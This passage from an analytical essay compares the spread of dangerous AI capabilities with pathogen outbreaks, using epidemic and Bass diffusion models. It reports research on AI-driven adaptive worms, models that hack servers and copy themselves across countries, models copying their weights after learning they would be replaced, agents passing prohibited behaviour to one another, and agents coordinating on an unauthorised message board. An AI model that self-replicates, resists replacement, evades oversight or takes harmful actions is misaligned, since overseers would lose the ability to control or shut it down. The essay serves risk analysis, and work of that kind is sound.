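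Commey's comparison assumes that routes are independent and that acquisition rates stay constant. The chip example suggests that average rates can make attackers look faster than they are likely to be, which would bias the comparison towards release. If rates rise over several years, the comparison would later be biased towards withholding, because withholding a model would give less and less protection.

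Developers may also rank the policies differently than the public does. Controlled access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it delays any attacker. Open release can attract customers to a company's other products or undercut a competitor, while other people are harmed by any misuse. Because of these financial interests, neither kind of developer is a neutral judge of whether others will have the capability anyway.

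If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model no longer affects what that state can do, and may leave defenders worse off. Even then, there are ways to help defenders without publishing the model. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its servers, Commey suggested that incident responders keep a vetted model on their own machines, which the developer would not have to publish. Another possibility is an emergency mode, in which a provider lifts some safeguards for identified responders working on a particular case and records what they do.

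## Where the comparison with pathogens holds and where it fails

People who want to keep a dangerous AI model from spreading often use terms from disease control, such as containment, escape and outbreak. The comparison also suggests how to respond to a leak. Health workers ended smallpox by finding patients and stopping them from infecting others, and once no patients were left, the disease did not return. If dangerous capabilities spread in the same way, a quick and thorough response to a leak could end the danger for good.

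### Who has compared AI with disease

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that assigns its models to AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. That autumn, Anthropic explained that any new AI model can have dangerous abilities nobody foresaw. This strains the comparison a little, because a laboratory usually knows which organism it is about to handle and can choose the precautions beforehand, while a developer has to train and test a model to find out how dangerous it is. Anthropic used the comparison only for careful handling, so it implies nothing about how a model would spread after getting out.

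In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent describe unsafe behaviour as an infection that one AI agent can pass to another. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. An agent that would hardly ever break a rule on its own may still do so when another agent's work presents the violation as normal, so a large group of mostly reliable agents could behave unsafely together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar terms for malicious instructions that each agent passes on to the next, and warns that a company cannot see or control how they travel through other organisations' agents.

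### Five assumptions

Anyone who compares a dangerous capability as a whole to a pathogen assumes that the capability copies itself, that every case comes from an earlier one, that copying introduces changes, that hosts can become immune, and that ending all the cases ends the threat.

| Assumption | Influenza virus | Model weights | Exploits | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It copies itself | Yes, inside a host's cells | No, people copy the file | Only as part of a worm, a program that spreads by itself | No, people publish and teach it |
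| Every case descends from another | Almost always | No, others can train an equivalent | No, others can find the same flaw | No, others can work it out |
| Copying introduces changes | Yes, at random | No, but people modify their copies | No, but attackers adapt their copies | Yes, people misunderstand it or improve it |
| Hosts become immune | Yes, for a while | No | Yes, when owners patch that flaw | No |
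| Ending all cases ends the threat | Not if animals or freezers still hold the virus | No | Not while the flaw remains | No |

Model weights spread only when people decide to copy them, and governments can influence those decisions with laws and contracts, which have no effect on a virus. But someone with influenza typically infects one or two others, and each new infection gives health workers another chance to step in. Someone who uploads weights to a popular website can supply thousands of people in a day, with no chain of contacts to interrupt. Knowledge also spreads through people, but its practical part can take years to learn, so it usually spreads more slowly than a file or an infection.

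### Where new cases come from

The comparison fails most seriously over where new cases come from, and two equations make the difference exact. Let F be the share of a population that has caught a disease. In a simple epidemic model in which nobody recovers,

dF/dt = qF(1 − F)

The left side is how fast the infected share, F, grows. On the right, q is the rate at which one case infects others when nearly everybody is still healthy, and 1 − F is the share left to infect. If F is zero, the right side is zero too, however infectious the disease, because there are no cases to infect anyone.

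In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, published a similar equation for how households take up new products such as televisions:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The q term still describes people who follow the example of those who already have the product. Bass added p for people who buy it without that influence, so the share F now grows at the rate p even when F is zero. For a dangerous capability, q covers copying and anything else later holders get from earlier ones, and p covers independent development.

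Suppose 100 companies and institutes could develop some dangerous capability, each at a rate of 3% a year, and every existing copy vanishes. Their rates add up to 3 a year, so the first new holder appears after four months on average. The chance of a year passing without one is 5%. A government that could erase each new copy as soon as it appeared would have to do so about three times a year. To raise the average wait to ten years, it would have to cut the number of possible developers from 100 to about three, or cut each one's rate to 0.1%. This assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently.

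The next table uses the same p of 0.03. A q of 1 means that each holder initially passes the capability to about one new holder a year.

| Starting with no holders | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only (p = 0, q = 1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent development only (p = 0.03, q = 0) | 3% | 9% | 14% |
| Both | 5% | 38% | 83% |

When both terms are present, the first few holders develop the capability independently and most later holders copy it. Controls on copying are still very useful, since they keep the share of holders at 14% after five years instead of 83%. But they can't keep it at zero, as controls on transmission could for a disease that spreads only from existing cases.

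The difference also affects how investigators can respond. In the later years of the smallpox campaign, health workers looked for patients, then traced and vaccinated the people around them. This worked because the next patient would almost certainly be someone who had been near the last one. If a model leaked to a few people, investigators could trace contacts in much the same way. They could not find an independent developer this way, because that developer may never have had contact with anyone who held the model.

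### Diseases that come back

Some diseases have an equivalent of p, because people can catch them from animals even after they stop spreading between people. Smallpox did not, because it infected only people, and no animal could reintroduce it. Yellow fever also infects monkeys. Campaigns in the early twentieth century cleared it from many cities in the Americas but could not eradicate it, because mosquitoes kept carrying the virus from forest monkeys to people. Ebola caused no recorded outbreak of human illness between 1979 and 1994, then came back, presumably from an animal.

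Laboratories can also be a source of infection. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Less than a year later, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and died. She worked in the same building as a laboratory that kept the virus.

The H1N1 influenza subtype also returned, in 1977, after a much longer absence. It had disappeared from people in 1957, when another subtype displaced it. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, scientists isolated it again in two parts of China in May and June 1977, and the Soviet Union identified its first patient on 1 November. People under 20 were the most affected, because they were born too late to have become immune through earlier exposure.

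The virus's genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. If it had been spreading unnoticed between people, its genes should have changed a great deal since then. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* explains that it could hardly have lain dormant in a person either, because influenza has no known dormant phase. The remaining possibility was that somebody had kept it in a freezer.

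Researchers dispute how the 1977 H1N1 influenza virus could have got out of a freezer. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, consider a laboratory accident, an escape from a live-vaccine trial, and deliberate release as a weapon. They conclude that the virus matched the old strains too closely for its return to be a likely natural event, but that the evidence cannot settle which explanation is right. They wrote during an American debate over whether to fund experiments that could make influenza viruses more dangerous. Opponents had cited the 1977 outbreak as a laboratory accident, but Rozo and Gronvall thought the outbreak less relevant because the other explanations were also very plausible.

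*A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* argues that an accident during vaccine research caused the pandemic. In 1976 a small outbreak of swine influenza among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, led the United States to begin a national vaccination programme, and other countries started their own H1N1 research. China's leading influenza virologist later disclosed that the country's military had carried out large vaccine studies that year. In this account, researchers thawed the old strains to prepare for a possible pandemic and accidentally released them. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also treats the release as an accident. It notes that many samples from the pandemic, though not all, were sensitive to temperature, as viruses weakened for live vaccines typically are.

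Others have doubted that the virus leaked. Pielke recounts in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* that the WHO ruled out a leak in January 1978 and suggested in 1979 that the virus might have come from chickens. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* accepts that a leak is possible but points out that one of the virus's genes resembled that of a strain from 1947 rather than 1950, so the virus may have been a mixture that could have formed naturally. It also argues that the laboratory responsible would have admitted the leak by now, but this argument is weak because a government laboratory would have had strong reasons to stay silent. The evidence that somebody had stored the virus is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way it escaped.

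Whichever explanation is right, the disease came back after twenty years in which nobody is known to have had it, and the virus's descendants then circulated for about another thirty years. Stored samples still carry this risk. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that in 2005 laboratories in 18 countries received by mistake sets of test samples containing H2N2, a subtype that had not circulated since 1968. Health authorities asked the laboratories to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed.

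### Viruses rebuilt from their sequences

A frozen sample descends from an earlier case, so the 1977 virus still had an unbroken line of ancestors. A virus can also return without a surviving sample. In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. It could paralyse mice but was much weaker than the natural virus. The project took about three years and relied on a very experienced team, including Wimmer, who had studied poliovirus for decades.

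In 2005 researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several other institutions rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. No live sample existed, so Jeffery Taubenberger's group had spent almost ten years piecing together its sequence from victims' preserved tissue. Terrence Tumpey then recreated the virus in a high-security laboratory. It killed mice within days, and further experiments suggested that several of its genes contributed to its severity.

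Horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature, was harder to reconstruct than poliovirus because its genome is about 28 times as long. David Evans, Ryan Noyce and Seth Lederman published their reconstruction in 2018, as part of work towards a vaccine. The project reportedly took about half a year and cost about $100,000. After that, few could plausibly deny that someone could do the same with smallpox. A WHO advisory committee reported that the work had not needed exceptional skill, money or time. This probably understates the skill, since Evans had spent much of his career studying poxviruses.

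These projects raised p above zero for viruses that no longer circulate, but p remains small. Anyone trying to bring back smallpox would need specialists, a suitable laboratory, and a reason to risk killing themselves and their families. Many companies, by contrast, want to build more capable AI models and can make money by doing so. Training a model of a given standard also gets cheaper every year. The comparison therefore fits an extinct virus in 2026 better than an AI model, but it no longer fits even the virus completely.

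### Changes and family trees

Viruses such as influenza make frequent mistakes when they copy themselves. Most are useless or harmful to the virus, but the few that help it spread become common. A computer can copy a model's weights perfectly, so all the copies share the same strengths and faults. Shared faults can help defenders. In 2017, for example, a researcher stopped much of the WannaCry worm's spread by triggering an off-switch shared by its copies.

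Models change after release because people change them on purpose. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models from which users have deliberately removed every safeguard. A person can make a useful change in the first copy, whereas a virus might need many generations before one appeared by chance.

Copying mistakes also help investigators trace a virus, because they accumulate at a fairly steady rate. If a virus's genes change by 0.3% a year, two samples from the same line of descent taken 27 years apart should differ by about 8%. The 1977 influenza virus differed far less than that from the strains of 1950. *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977* explains that a frozen strain is missing the years of change it would have gone through in people. An investigator who does not know that a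 strain was frozen will misjudge when two viruses had their last common ancestor.

Unlike pathogen genomes, model weights don't change simply because time passes, so investigators who find the same weights on two computers can't tell from the files who passed them to whom, or when. Further training does leave differences, but their size depends on the amount of training, not the time elapsed.

Investigators who compare influenza samples can also assume that the samples share an ancestor and need only work out how closely they are related, whereas those who test models for copied weights or distillation must first establish whether the models are related at all.

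### Patches and immunity

A patched computer resembles a vaccinated person because the exploit no longer works on it. The protection covers one flaw, much as a vaccine may cover only some strains. It starts as soon as the patch is installed correctly and, unlike much immunity to disease, does not wear off. But attackers can learn from a released patch how to exploit machines that don't have it yet, whereas vaccinating people does not make a virus more dangerous to everyone else.

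Vaccination also protects people who have not had it. If each case of a disease would infect R others in a population without immunity, the disease dies out once more than

1 − 1/R

of the population is immune. For an R of 5, roughly the figure for smallpox, that is 80%. The same arithmetic applies approximately to a worm that can only move from one infected computer to its neighbours. It does not apply to a criminal who can try an exploit on every machine connected to the internet. If 99% of owners have installed the patch, the remaining 1% are no harder for the criminal to reach than before.

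On the other hand, patching every machine would achieve more than destroying every copy of an exploit. Neither someone who had kept a copy nor someone who later found the same flaw independently could use it, so patching eliminates both of Bass's terms for that exploit. Defenders have no equivalent for a model that can write exploits, because it can write new ones for flaws that nobody has repaired. There is also nothing like a vaccine against knowledge, since a person who has learned a dangerous method can decide not to use it but will not easily forget it.

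### Worms that devise their own attacks

The comparison with pathogens fits self-copying software better than it fits weights or knowledge. Computer scientists have used it since the 1980s, when Fred Cohen's research made "computer virus" a technical term. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic equations to such programs. An ordinary worm spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Patched machines are immune, and the outbreak ends if owners remove every copy.

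Until recently, a worm could use only the flaws its programmers had chosen in advance, so patching those flaws was enough to stop it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that works out a different attack for each machine. The researchers gave it an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for a week each time. On average it took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average, and for seven at most.

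The worm could also use flaws made public after its model was trained. Three machines had flaws disclosed in April and May 2026. With public information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching a single flaw would therefore protect a machine from an older worm, but not from this one if the machine had another weakness.

Guan and colleagues made their test network easier to attack than a real one by planting at least one usable flaw on every machine and running no antivirus software or active firewall. Even so, only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and the worm did well mainly because many copies kept trying. In the main runs, a shared pool of processors ran the AI model, so the worm did not have to set the model up on each captured machine. In a separate test, that setup worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Because the main runs used so few machines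 and a shared pool of processors, the results are weak evidence of how fast such a worm would spread on the internet.

The worm fits most of the five assumptions. It copies itself, and every infected machine in the test traced back to one attacker. It can rewrite its own code, so its descendants may differ. Removing it from every infected machine would end an outbreak, but anyone who had kept the program could start another, just as influenza remained in a freezer after 1957. Somebody else could also write a new worm, so Guan and colleagues withheld the program and left important details out of their paper.

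### Models that copy themselves

An AI model that escaped human control could try to spread in a similar way. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research told models to break into a server and install a complete working copy of an AI model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6%, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. The Claude models copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own.

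The copies could continue the process. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The targets were easy, each with a single simple flaw and no other defences.

As in an epidemic, the number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy on average before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of 33%, that takes more than three attempts. When copies of the larger Qwen model attacked a second and third target, the rates fell to 9% and 6%, so a copy would need about 11 and 17 attempts respectively. Software can keep retrying, so growth depends heavily on how quickly defenders notice and how many suitable machines the software can reach. Suitable machines are limited because few poorly defended ones have a powerful graphics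 processor to spare.

In some runs, the model downloaded fresh weights from Hugging Face instead of sending its own, which nobody had suggested. A public store of weights therefore acts much like an animal that carries a disease, because defenders could clean every infected machine and the weights would still be available for the next outbreak.

AISI uses simplified tasks to test many of the separate skills involved. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and staying on a machine. At that point, AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models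 did try to copy themselves. In one, more than half of the models did so when put under operational pressure. In the other, some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Both studies put models in situations that encouraged this behaviour, so they don't establish how often it would happen in normal use.

Developers have reduced the role of self-copying in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards, made it only a checkpoint in the 2024 version of its policy, and dropped it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards in the 2026 version. OpenAI also no longer makes releases depend on it. These decisions look harder to defend after the results of 2026.

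Barnett thinks that a catastrophically dangerous model could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down if it could copy itself and adapt to attempts to stop it. He cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with pulses from high-altitude explosions, and warns that even these might fail. He also notes that a model could spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. As with diseases, how well a model spreads is a separate question from how much damage it can do.

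### Agents that lead one another astray

Behaviour can also pass between AI agents without any model copying itself. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports simulations in which harmful content spread through material that agents shared. Of the 318 agents infected in 12 runs, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Some agents were infected too late to spread the content, but 43% of those infected early enough still infected nobody. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. Transmission was similarly uneven in the 2003 SARS outbreak. This pattern suggests that screening what the most widely read agents share could prevent much of the spread.

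Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent takes up another's bad behaviour. They gave four models 20 tasks, and in normal conditions each model did something prohibited in at most one. They then had the models take over work from an agent that had been set up to misbehave and was about to take a prohibited step. The models carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of the tasks, more often than when somebody asked for it directly. Twenty tasks are too few to show that a model rarely misbehaves by itself, since a model that misbehaved in a tenth of tasks would still have about a 12% chance of completing all 20 without doing so. The experiment also did not test whether the behaviour would pass to a third agent.

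Their model of the process has a reproduction number like that of a disease:

R = contacts × chance of adoption

Contacts are the other agents that a misbehaving agent reaches before it corrects itself or someone stops it. If it reaches five and each has a 40% chance of adopting the behaviour, R is 2 and the behaviour can spread. If separating the agents cuts the number of contacts to two, R falls to 0.8, and each agent that starts misbehaving leads to an average of five affected agents, including itself, before the spread stops. Agents do not stay immune, because resetting one also removes whatever experience had made it resist.

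The Tencent model also gives each agent a small chance of starting to misbehave without a bad example, which plays the same role as Bass's p. If one decision in a million goes wrong in this way and a company's agents make two million decisions a day, there is about an 86% chance that at least one agent will start misbehaving without a bad example that day. Stopping every infected agent would therefore end the current outbreak, but another could still start.

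The two sources can be hard to tell apart. During OpenAI's tests in July 2026, for example, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents may have told one another about the board through a hidden connection. They accept that the agents might instead have found it independently, or through something in the instructions they all received. Cutting the hidden connection would have kept the agents apart in the first case but made little difference in the others.
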